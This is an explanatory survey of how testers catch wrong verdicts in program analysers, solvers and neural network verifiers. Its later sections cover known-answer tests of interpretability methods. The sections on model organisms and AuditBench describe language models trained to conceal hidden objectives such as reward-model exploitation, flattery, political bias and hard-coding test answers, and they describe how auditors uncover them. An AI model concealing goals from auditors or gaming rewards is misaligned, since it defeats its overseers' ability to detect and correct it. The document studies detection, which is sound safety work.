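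Stronger claims soon need longer proofs. h₁ ranges from 0 to 2, so the two ranges together show that the output lies between −1 and 2. The output never falls below 0, but proving this takes two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is 2x₂. Otherwise, h₂ is 0 and the output is h₁. Each additional component of this kind can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could require more than a billion cases. A certificate that uses only ranges stays short, but in a large network the ranges may become too wide to be useful.

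Even a tight bound on h₂ would not show what the component represents. A researcher could call the component a "borzoi detector" and the certificate would still be valid, because the proof does not use the label.

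## How are verifiers and program analysers caught giving wrong verdicts?

Most verifiers and program analysers return a verdict, such as "holds", without a certificate that the user could check, so testers have to look for wrong verdicts in other ways.

An analyser can warn about an error that cannot happen or miss one that can. Suppose a program reads a number from 1 to 10 and divides 100 by it. The program can never divide by zero, so an analyser that warns about this has needlessly failed to prove the program safe. If the program also accepts 0, an analyser that reports it safe has a soundness bug.

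Every sound analyser fails to verify some safe programs, because no general procedure can settle every question about what programs do. Developers accept many such failures in exchange for soundness or speed. But if a tool that promises soundness reports an unsafe program as safe, the tool always has a fault.

### Comparing analysers with one another

*Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2018) compares six analysers of C programs. Its tool, α-Diff, takes a program and inserts an assertion that some expression never equals a chosen number. It then runs all six analysers, each of which answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".

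One of the test programs counts to 100,000:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < 100000) {
    assert i != 13;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The assertion fails when i reaches 13. Four analysers reported the failure, and a fifth, CBMC, ran out of time and returned "unknown". The sixth, SMACK, returned "safe". SMACK contained a shortcut that replaced large constants in competition problems with smaller ones. Here it changed 100,000 to 10, so the loop stopped before i reached 13.

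The researchers also tried the program with a different assertion after the loop, that i is not 10. The assertion is true because i is 100,000 by then, and the other five analysers proved it, but SMACK reported a violation. The same shortcut had caused a soundness bug in one test and a false alarm in the other. SMACK's developers confirmed both problems but kept the shortcut because it was intentional.

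When analysers disagree, α-Diff cannot determine which is right, so it ranks the possible errors. An analyser is δ-unsound on a program if it answers "safe" and δ others answer "unsafe", and a person should investigate the cases with the largest δ first. SMACK was 4-unsound on the program above.

This ranking can point to the wrong tool. CPAchecker was 3-unsound on one program, although its verdict was correct. The three analysers that contradicted it could not analyse individual bits precisely and had raised false alarms. Klinger and colleagues found no mistakes of this kind when at least four analysers contradicted the suspected tool.

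One analyser's verdict can also outweigh the majority's. CBMC explores a program's real executions up to some limit, without approximating them. If it returns "unsafe", some run breaks the assertion, unless CBMC itself has a bug. Any analyser that returns "safe" is then wrong, however many others return the same verdict. A "safe" verdict from CBMC doesn't prove that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong, because the violation may lie beyond CBMC's limit. The comparison is therefore better at exposing soundness bugs than needless failures.

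α-Diff made 25,960 test programs from 1,393 programs. These revealed ten distinct soundness or precision faults in four of the six analysers: CPAchecker, Crab, SeaHorn and SMACK. The researchers reported nine, and the developers confirmed all nine and fixed three within hours. One fault made CPAchecker accept the claim that 2x is never 0 when x could be any integer, including 0. Five of the six analysers had competed in an annual verification contest, which had not revealed any of these faults.

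### When both analysers are right

Two analysers can disagree because they interpret the same program differently. If a C program reads a variable before giving it a value, the C standard allows anything to happen next. Crab, SeaHorn and SMACK read programs through LLVM, the compiler system from the earlier tests. LLVM may simplify such a program by assuming that the variable is 0. An assertion that the variable is 0 then holds for the simplified program, but it can fail if someone compiles the original differently.

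Klinger and colleagues asked professional C programmers about three programs with behaviour of this kind. Of the 12 whose answers they kept, 10 considered the programs unsafe. An analyser that reports "safe" may be right about the compiled program, but that is not what most of these programmers wanted to know.

Arithmetic causes similar disagreements. An unsigned 32-bit number returns to 0 when a program adds 1 to its largest value, so the claim "x + 1 is greater than x" is false for that value. SeaHorn assumed that numbers have no upper limit, which makes the claim true. If the documentation states this assumption, the verdict is not a programming error, but it may still mislead a user who has not read the documentation.

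A tester therefore has to find out what each tool assumes before calling a disagreement a bug. The tester can also avoid programs where the assumptions matter, as Csmith did for compilers.

### A second kernel for a proof assistant

Proof assistants leave less room for legitimate disagreement. Lean, for example, passes every finished proof to a *kernel*, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. Two kernels that implement the same rules should accept the same proofs, unless one runs out of time or memory. A second kernel can therefore serve as a pseudo-oracle for the first.

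Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean, whereas the official kernel is in C++. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

Agreement on mathlib shows that both kernels accept many ordinary proofs. It is much weaker evidence that they reject false ones, because people wrote mathlib's proofs to be correct. A tester looking for soundness bugs should give both kernels damaged or deliberately false proofs. Comparisons between SAT proof checkers, described in the previous section, exposed several that accepted false proofs. Like any pseudo-oracle, a second kernel cannot reveal a mistake in the rules both kernels implement.

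### Changes that should not affect the verdict

A tester with only one verifier can use metamorphic relations. If two programs mean the same thing, a verifier should give both the same verdict.

Chen and Furia (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, used this relation to test Boogie, a verifier with its own language, into which several other verifiers translate their programs. One of their examples has five declarations:

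1. There is a function h from integers to integers.
2. If x > y, then h(x) > y.
3. There is an array a of integers.
4. If i is at least 0, then a[i] < a[i+1].
5. For any i of at least 0, procedure p returns h(a[i+1]), and this result must be greater than a[i].

The procedure is correct. By the fourth declaration, a[i+1] is greater than a[i], so by the second, h(a[i+1]) is greater than a[i] too. The order of the declarations doesn't affect this argument, and Boogie's manual says it doesn't matter. Yet Boogie verified the procedure in only 60 of the 120 possible orders and failed to verify it in the rest. One of the researchers discovered the problem during a live demonstration.

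Boogie sends logical formulas to z3 to check, so either program could have been responsible. Chen and Furia translated all 120 versions for another verifier, Why3, which also used z3, and Why3 verified every one. This suggests that the way Boogie wrote its formulas was at least partly responsible.

They then wrote a tool that makes harmless changes to Boogie programs. It reorders declarations, splits a program between files, combines two conditions into one with "and", or adds the assertion "true". The newest version of Boogie they tested could verify 113 of the 135 original programs. For 13 of these 113, at least one of 100 changed versions failed to verify. Further tests that used one type of change at a time raised the total to 16.

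The mixed tests on those 13 programs produced 350 failures. Boogie ran out of time in 252 of them, reported that it could not prove the program in 88, and wrongly reported a type error in 10. Small programs were fairly robust, while large ones generated by other verifiers failed most often.

These failures are needless if Boogie was right to verify the original programs, and they may lead users to spend hours looking for a mistake in a correct program. To find a soundness bug with the same changes, a tester would have to apply them to a program known to be wrong and see whether Boogie accepted any rewritten version. A program that Boogie merely failed to verify would not be enough, because it may be correct.

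### Rules that only one analyser checks

Differential testing needs two tools that check the same thing, which often severely restricts its use. PMD and SonarQube are popular analysers that look for violations of coding rules in Java programs. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier count of 304 rules in PMD and 545 in SonarQube, with only 74 in each having a counterpart in the other. Comparing the two tools can therefore test about 24% of PMD's rules and 14% of SonarQube's.

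Cui and colleagues studied 350 past faults in the analysers PMD, SonarQube and SpotBugs to learn which features of Java programs had triggered them. They used these features to design changes that preserve a program's meaning, then checked whether the analysers gave the same warnings on the changed programs.

The changes revealed 14 new faults, 13 in PMD and one in SpotBugs. In 12 cases the analyser missed a violation, and in two it raised a false alarm. Differential testing could not have found ten of the 14 faults because they affected rules with no counterpart in another analyser. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed 11 of the faults and fixed nine of them.

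The researchers also changed some programs by hand. One program set c to 0 and then tested whether c differed from 0. SonarQube correctly gave a warning, because it has a rule against tests whose result is always the same. When the researchers moved c out of the function and made it a constant, the warning disappeared, although the test's result was still always the same. The developers confirmed that SonarQube could not work out the value of a constant defined outside the function.

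These results don't show that metamorphic testing is better in general. An analyser that misses a violation both before and after a change still satisfies the relation, but comparing its verdicts with a second analyser's might expose the mistake.

### Fusing formulas with known verdicts

A tester can avoid that weakness by making test problems whose answers are known. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su introduced *semantic fusion*, which makes such problems for SMT solvers such as Z3. It combines two formulas with the same known verdict into a more complicated one that must also have that verdict.

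Consider two formulas about whole numbers:

- x > 3 and x < 5, which has the solution x = 4.
- y > 10 and y < 12, which has the solution y = 11.

The tester introduces a new variable z, intended to equal x + y. Since x is then z − y and y is z − x, the tester can replace some uses of x and y with these expressions. Joining the results with "and" gives:

x > 3 and z − y < 5 and z − x > 10 and y < 12

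The two formulas now share variables, so a solver can't deal with them separately. The tester still knows that x = 4, y = 11 and z = 15 is a solution, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. If a verifier had used the solver to search for an input that breaks a program, this mistake would make the verifier report that a faulty program had been proved correct.

Fusing two unsatisfiable formulas takes more care. No whole number satisfies "x > 3 and x < 4" or "y > 7 and y < 8". The tester joins these with "or", makes the replacements and adds the equation for z:

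((x > 3 and z − y < 4) or (y > 7 and z − x < 8)) and z = x + y

The equation forces z − y to equal x and z − x to equal y, so both halves remain impossible to satisfy. Without the equation, x = 5, y = 0 and z = 0 would be a solution. A solver that returns "satisfiable" for the full formula is wrong, and would give a verifier a false counterexample.

In four months of testing, fusion revealed 45 confirmed bugs in two leading solvers, z3 and CVC4. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, and the rest included crashes. As with any known-answer test, the tester needs to be right about the original formulas, because if one of them is mislabelled, the fused formula may be too.

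### Injecting false witnesses

Testers can also look for soundness bugs by giving a checking system an answer they know to be false. One target is zero-knowledge proof systems, which let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. A toolchain first translates the calculation into equations. The prover then supplies a witness (a value for every variable), and the system should accept only if those values satisfy the equations.

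Suppose a program finds the remainder b when x is divided by 2. The equations should require that x = 2q + b and that b is 0 or 1. For x = 5, the correct witness has q = 2 and b = 1. If the toolchain leaves out the condition on b, this witness still satisfies the equations, so ordinary tests pass. But q = 1 and b = 3 also satisfy them, because 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. A dishonest prover could then "prove" that the remainder is 3.

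To test a zero-knowledge toolchain, the tester runs a program normally, changes a value in the resulting witness and checks whether the system still accepts the witness. In 2026, researchers found 13 bugs in zero-knowledge toolchains by injecting false witnesses. The tester has to make sure the altered witness is false, since some programs allow several valid ones.

### Checking an analyser's claims against real runs

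Some analysers describe a program's behaviour in more detail than "safe" or "unsafe", and a tester can check the description by running the program. For example, if an analyser reports that a function always returns a positive number, the tester can add this to the function as an assertion and run it on random inputs. If the function ever returns 0, the analyser's report was wrong.

Ferreiro, Casso and colleagues (2025), in *Checkification*, used this method on CiaoPP, an analyser of more than half a million lines of code for the programming language Ciao. CiaoPP writes its claims in the same notation that Ciao uses for run-time checks, so the researchers could turn each claim into a check, generate random inputs and run the program. This revealed many bugs, most of which the developers have confirmed or fixed. Some of the bugs were outside the analyser, and a failed check can also mean that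 the check itself is faulty.

This method finds soundness bugs but not needlessly vague claims. If a function always returns a number from 1 to 10, an analyser that reports only "it returns a number" will never fail a check. Some claims are also hard to disprove by running the program. For example, no finite run can disprove the claim that a program eventually stops.

Neural network verifiers can use the same idea. Many of them calculate a range that should contain every possible value of each component. If a verifier gives a component a range of 0 to 1 and an allowed input produces 1.2, the range is wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a tool in the 2026 verification competition, checks itself for soundness bugs with comparisons of this kind.

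### Networks with hidden counterexamples

In the 2023 neural network verification competition, a version of the verifier Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in one set, and no other tool could contradict it. The verdicts later turned out to be unsound.

*SoundnessBench* addresses this problem with networks that contain known counterexamples. These counterexamples must be hard to find, because most verifiers begin with a quick *adversarial attack*, which repeatedly adjusts the input to bring the network closer to a wrong answer. If the attack finds the counterexample, the verifier correctly reports a violation and never runs the code that attempts a proof.

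The developers chose random inputs with random labels, and for each model selected ten inputs to receive a counterexample. Each planted counterexample was an altered version of the original input, close to the largest change ε that the property allowed. The network then had to learn two things at once:

- It should give the planted input a particular wrong label. If s_right and s_wrong are the network's scores for the two labels, training minimised a penalty of max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01). This reaches zero when the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training had no reason to increase the lead further. A larger lead made the counterexample easier to find.
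- It should give the correct label to every other altered input that an attack could find. During training, the developers repeatedly attacked the network and trained it on the results.

These aims conflict, and training against a new attack often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones. The developers therefore trained it on the results of the last 300 rounds of attacks together.

They then attacked each network much more heavily, with up to 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and discarded any counterexample whose problem the attacks could solve. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 models, 206 remained hidden. In two models that the developers examined, changing a hidden counterexample by less than 0.001 on average restored the correct answer. Each model also came with ten ordinary problems, so that a verifier's developers could not pass by always reporting a violation.

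The developers tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou. Any "holds" on a problem with a hidden counterexample was a soundness bug.

| Verifier | Where it wrongly reported "holds" |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One network with tanh functions and two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None, but it could not handle the transformers |
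| PyRAT | None, but it could not handle the transformers |

Average pooling moves a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. A window three pixels wide might move three pixels at a time or only one. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on a library that assumed the window always moved by its own width, so they gave wrong results without warning when it did not. With one of its two search strategies, each verifier wrongly approved all ten cases with hidden counterexamples in the two networks.

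The hidden counterexamples exposed the fault, and the library's developers corrected it. Comparing these two verifiers would have missed it, because they shared the code that contained it. Marabou's developers suspected a problem with an outside solver but did not find the exact cause.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 neural network verification competition included two sets of problems designed to test whether verifiers are correct. For one set, Edoardo Manino built 100 networks from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution, so the right verdict is known before any verifier runs.

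α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck solved all 100 problems. CORA solved 99 and received one penalty. SuperSimple, a basic verifier meant as a baseline, received 14 penalties.

The other set was a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems. Vibecheck solved 53 without a penalty. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, solved 59 but received one penalty, and NeuralSAT received eight. The counterexamples were no longer well hidden from the best tools, since α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. This makes the benchmark a weaker test of those tools' proofs, because a verifier that finds a counterexample does not attempt a proof.

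Ladner and colleagues penalise tools for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so a penalty does not always mean a soundness bug, and the totals do not show how often each tool falsely reported "holds". Across the main problems, Agate received the most penalties, with 955, followed by NeuralSAT with 94 and nnenum with 58. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

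Rounding causes further disputes. Suppose a property requires an output to always be above 0. One tool submits a counterexample, an input for which it calculates −0.00001, but the organisers' software calculates 0.00002. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only approximately, so this tool and one that reported "holds" could both count as right.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet its conditions exactly. A tool still gets its points if the output misses by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers penalise tools that reported "holds" only when a counterexample passes without any tolerance. The organisers acknowledge that their calculation also involves rounding, so a verdict very close to the boundary may still depend on the software.

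The most doubtful result involved 200 problems about vision transformers. ACT reported verifying all 200, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, verified 123. No tool found a counterexample to any, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed problems with counterexamples that an attack could easily find, and they warn that the set may not reveal soundness bugs.

ACT may have been better at these problems, but its seven penalties on another set of 72 problems give some reason for doubt. On that set, several tools proved 64 properties and found counterexamples to the other eight. ACT also solved 64 true properties but only one of the false ones. On the remaining seven, it may have wrongly reported "holds" or submitted invalid counterexamples, and the published totals don't show which. Settling the question would require either a counterexample to one of ACT's 200 verdicts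 or a checked proof of each.

Vibecheck finished second overall and received no penalties. A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote it in two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The lack of penalties means that no accepted counterexample contradicted any of its several thousand verdicts, but Vibecheck could still be unsound.

SobolBox shows that a good competition record is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. It runs a network on many sample inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for even more extreme ones, and treats the resulting range as covering every possible output. An input it never tried could still produce an output outside that range, so SobolBox's developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Even so, 204 of these verdicts stood in the main competition, where SobolBox received only two penalties and got full marks on two sets of problems.

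The organisers plan to use known answers as the ground truth where they exist. In the longer term, they aim to require a proof with every "holds" verdict, which would let them reject an unsupported verdict even when nobody can find a counterexample.

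## Can interpretability methods be tested on models whose workings are known?

Interpretability researchers build a network whose behaviour they can already explain, then check whether a method finds that explanation. Developers of neural network verifiers used the same strategy when they hid counterexamples in networks so that they would know the right verdict in advance. This is a known-answer test, so it has the same weakness as Weyuker's simplified data. A success is evidence about other networks only if those networks resemble the one the researchers built.

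Researchers can build a network for testing interpretability methods by translating a written program into it, by training it to follow a chosen design, or by training an ordinary language model to behave in some unusual way. The last approach produces the most realistic models, but researchers then know only what the model does, not how it does it.

### Compiling a program into a network

Language models are *transformers*, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes.

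One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are x. For the input "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has four layers, but only two of them do anything. The last column shows importance scores that an imaginary interpretability method might give the layers.

| Layer | What it does | In the circuit? | Method's score |
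|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Nothing | No | 0.1 |
| First feed-forward layer | Marks each x with 1 and other characters with 0 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Second attention layer | Averages the marks up to each position | Yes | 0.7 |
| Second feed-forward layer | Nothing | No | 0.8 |

A *circuit* is the set of components that together produce a behaviour, here the two middle layers. A method can search for it by swapping a layer's activity (the numbers the layer produces) between runs. Suppose it runs the network on "xacx" but replaces the first feed-forward layer's activity with the activity from a run on "aaca". All the marks become 0, so the final output changes from 1/2 to 0. The same swap in the second feed-forward layer leaves the output at 1/2.

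One way to grade the method is to compare each layer in the circuit with each layer outside it, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the circuit's layer has the higher score. The method gets three of the four pairs right, but it scores the idle last layer above the attention layer that does the averaging. Its grade is therefore 0.75, where 1 is perfect and random scores would average 0.5.

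Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they store each variable separately, whereas trained networks seem to store many variables in overlapping patterns. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. They cut the network that counts x's from 14 stored numbers per position to six, with almost no loss of accuracy.

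A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost always right, but the outputs of its layers no longer closely matched the original's. It apparently encoded each number's target position differently. The researchers no longer knew exactly how the network carried out the program they had written. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

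### Training a network to follow a design

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a known circuit instead of setting the weights directly. They built on an existing technique that assigns each step of the circuit to a component of the network. During training, the technique swaps the activity of these components between runs and penalises the network if its output differs from the output expected from the circuit.

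This does not prevent other components from interfering. Suppose the design is to calculate 3x + 2 in component A, and the network adds up the outputs of three components:

- A = 3x + 2
- B = x
- C = −x

For x = 1, the output is correctly 5. If A's activity comes from a run with x = 5 instead, the output is 17, as the design predicts. But if only B's activity comes from that run, the output changes to 9, although B is not part of the design. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in output caused by swapping activity in a component outside the circuit.

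They produced 86 small networks this way. Most follow circuits from compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit found in the language model GPT-2. Compared with compiled networks, the new networks had a distribution of weights much closer to that of ordinary trained networks. A circuit-finding method called ACDC also behaved on them more as it did on ordinary networks.

Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of the networks to compare five circuit-finding methods. They graded the methods as in the example above, but on the connections between components. ACDC, which alters connections and measures the effect on the output, did clearly better than a method called subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found the two about equally good, but it relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand and may have gotten wrong.

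The way the researchers built the networks may have favoured ACDC. Subnetwork probing relies on *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. These networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they followed the design perfectly. The result is good evidence about these 16 networks, but subnetwork probing may do better on ordinary ones.

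The known answer is not completely certain either. Components outside the circuit had no effect when Gupta and colleagues swapped their activity or replaced it with an average, but some did when they set it to zero. Many researchers consider setting activity to zero an unreliable test, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

### Hiding an objective from human auditors

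Researchers cannot yet compile or design a full language model, but they can train an existing one to behave in a particular way and ask others to find out how it was trained. They call these models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' tools included a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a network's activity into many separate features that researchers then try to label.

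This shows that auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model conceals. But the exercise involved only one model and four teams, so it gives little idea of how often auditors would succeed or how much any one tool contributed. The same people also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which could repeat the audit as often as they liked. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, some versions learned from example conversations and others from invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to reveal its behaviour when asked, which gave 56 models.

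The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
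| Text completion: the model continues plain text, outside the chat format | About 35% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, with a second model varying the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent chooses how the model's reply begins, with a second model varying the prompts | 51.6% |
| Results from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
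| Steering: adding a pattern of activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them helped with some models but not others. Among models trained with the weaker method of concealment, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but made little difference for those that had learned from conversations. With the stronger method, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

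Results were much better in some individual cases. One model expressed doubts about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. (Despite its name, this is an interpretability method, not a test oracle.) But prefilling with a second model's help did slightly better, succeeding in 15 runs.

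These rates depend on the agent as well as the tool. One model wrote programs that stored the expected answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent features related to the format of programming-contest problems, a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same tool.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak to provide a reliable known answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the comparison model, Qwen3-14B.

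Sheshadri and colleagues found that each of their Llama models showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did, so the planting had some effect. But if a model rarely shows its behaviour, an auditor who reports nothing unusual may be describing the model accurately, and the benchmark will still count the report as a failure.

### Asking the model instead

An auditor who succeeds with an interpretability tool might have learned as much by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses 720 models designed to separate what the tool contributes from what the auditor could learn by asking. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about the case. It follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of these facts, such as "yes if the car is red and has been driven fewer than 50,000 miles".

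Some of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts. An AI agent received ten of a model's decisions and, in some tests, the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The agent then had to predict the model's other decisions.

Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any tool when their explanations were correct. Tools that used gradients improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points when the models gave no explanation or a false one. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the *logit lens* gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens converts a network's activity partway through a calculation into the words the network would produce if that activity were the final result.

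Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. The gradient tools mostly responded to whether a fact affected the decision, while the other tools' results depended mainly on which facts were in the input and what their values were. One of these other tools can therefore correctly indicate that the model has registered the car's colour without indicating whether the colour matters to the decision.

The researchers do not assume that a model stores its rule the way they wrote it. An agent that works out the rule has correctly described what the model does but may still be wrong about which components do it. A planted rule is therefore a weaker test of a claimed circuit than a compiled program is.

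### Does it matter how researchers plant a behaviour?

If the same behaviour is easy to find in one model and hard to find in another, a method's success on either is weak evidence that it will work on a third. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested for such differences using three harmless behaviours. The models were trained to believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food, or mention submarines in conversations about the military. The researchers planted each behaviour in small language models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that the versions showed the behaviour about equally often, since a stronger behaviour might be easier to find.

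The versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could reveal the behaviour. Most of the methods gave a finished model extra training. A more realistic method repeated the model's original training with some of the data altered, so the behaviour developed along with everything else the model learned. This often made the behaviour harder to find.

In another experiment, the researchers trained new models on the answers of models that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on the new models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly to have it. This may be because the original training texts had an unnatural style that left traces in the first models. The new models learned only from the first models' ordinary answers, so they may not have picked up those traces.

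This is good evidence that some common ways of planting behaviour make it unusually easy to find. However, the models were very small, and no training method was consistently the easiest or hardest. Adding unrelated training data, which should have made the behaviour harder to find, lowered the activation oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

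Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting can damage the rest of the model. One of the models with false beliefs about cakes repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The models from *Pando* that gave no explanations had also lost some of their ability to hold a conversation.

Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these *Pando* models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

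These results can be reconciled with those of Szablewski and colleagues. Unnatural training may leave traces that reveal a behaviour, and it may also damage the model in ways that hide the behaviour from some tools. Which effect is stronger could vary by tool. However, the evidence for the second effect is only a correlation, and the models also differed in other ways.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

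Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on unexpected behaviour that arose in ordinary training. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The script gave the inputs the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

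Nobody has a complete explanation of such a behaviour, but anyone can measure whether a particular edit to the prompt changes it. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would make a large difference. In some tests, it could also use one of three tools:

- An activation oracle.
- A sparse autoencoder.
- A *natural-language autoencoder*, which produces a written description of a network's activity.

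None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also tried overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools, but this did not help.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tool do better on planted behaviour. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in the model's activity even when the conversation is unrelated to it, so an auditor can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt. A tool may show that the model was processing the names "max" and "min" and a range of numbers, without showing that the names caused the mistake. Among edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

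The comparison is not quite fair. In an audit, the investigator looks for an unknown behaviour, whereas here the behaviour was known and the task was to predict whether an edit would change it. The researchers also did not let the predictor run the edit or alter the model's activity, and nobody knows how accurate a prediction could be without doing so. A better comparison would use the same task for planted and natural behaviours.

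Karvonen and colleagues also reviewed four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to a question in English because someone had translated the questions in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The cases therefore don't show that the autoencoder was needed, though its suggestions may have been right.

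In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This could make faults harder to catch by reading what a model writes, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the model's activity directly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published reports on its models already use interpretability tools where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Most of those results come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. An unreliable monitor can still help if investigators treat its reports as leads to check, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

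### What does failure on an easy case show?

The researchers who build these models know they are artificial. Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method cannot find the circuit in a tiny network with one task, it will not give accurate results on a large language model. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their hidden rules. On this view, failure on an artificial model rules a method out, even though success may not mean much.

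An ordinary program can be tested on easy inputs with known answers. If a program for logarithms gives the wrong answer for 100, it has a fault, however well it does on harder numbers, because 100 is one of the inputs it must handle. But an interpretability method doesn't need to work on networks built for testing. Its failure on them matters only if real models are at least as hard for it, and a small network with a simple task may be harder in some other way. For example, subnetwork probing may have done badly on Gupta and colleagues' networks because the gradients were unusually small, and the logit lens may have done badly on some of the *Pando* models because training had damaged them.

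The builders' argument is stronger when a method fails on models built in several different ways, since the same defect is unlikely to affect all of them. The sparse autoencoder, for example, gave little or no benefit on average in AuditBench, and none in *Pando* or in the tests on natural behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also got little useful information from it. It did help with the model that doubted AI regulation, so it has some use, but an auditor has good reason not to rely on it alone.

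A success is also stronger evidence that a method works when it holds across different kinds of model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method across several behaviours, base models and training methods, including on models that learned a behaviour second-hand. They also recommend comparing versions that show the behaviour equally often. Otherwise, a tool may seem better at reading one model's activity only because that model shows the behaviour more often.

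## What can be learned about an interpretability method when the model's workings are unknown?

Nobody designed the inner workings of an ordinary trained network, so a researcher who explains one has no known circuit or planted behaviour to check the explanation against. But a tester who sees a program return 2 as the sine of a real number can reject the result without knowing the correct value, because such a sine is never above 1. Researchers can reject some explanations in a similar way, for example by changing the network and seeing whether the explanation changes too.

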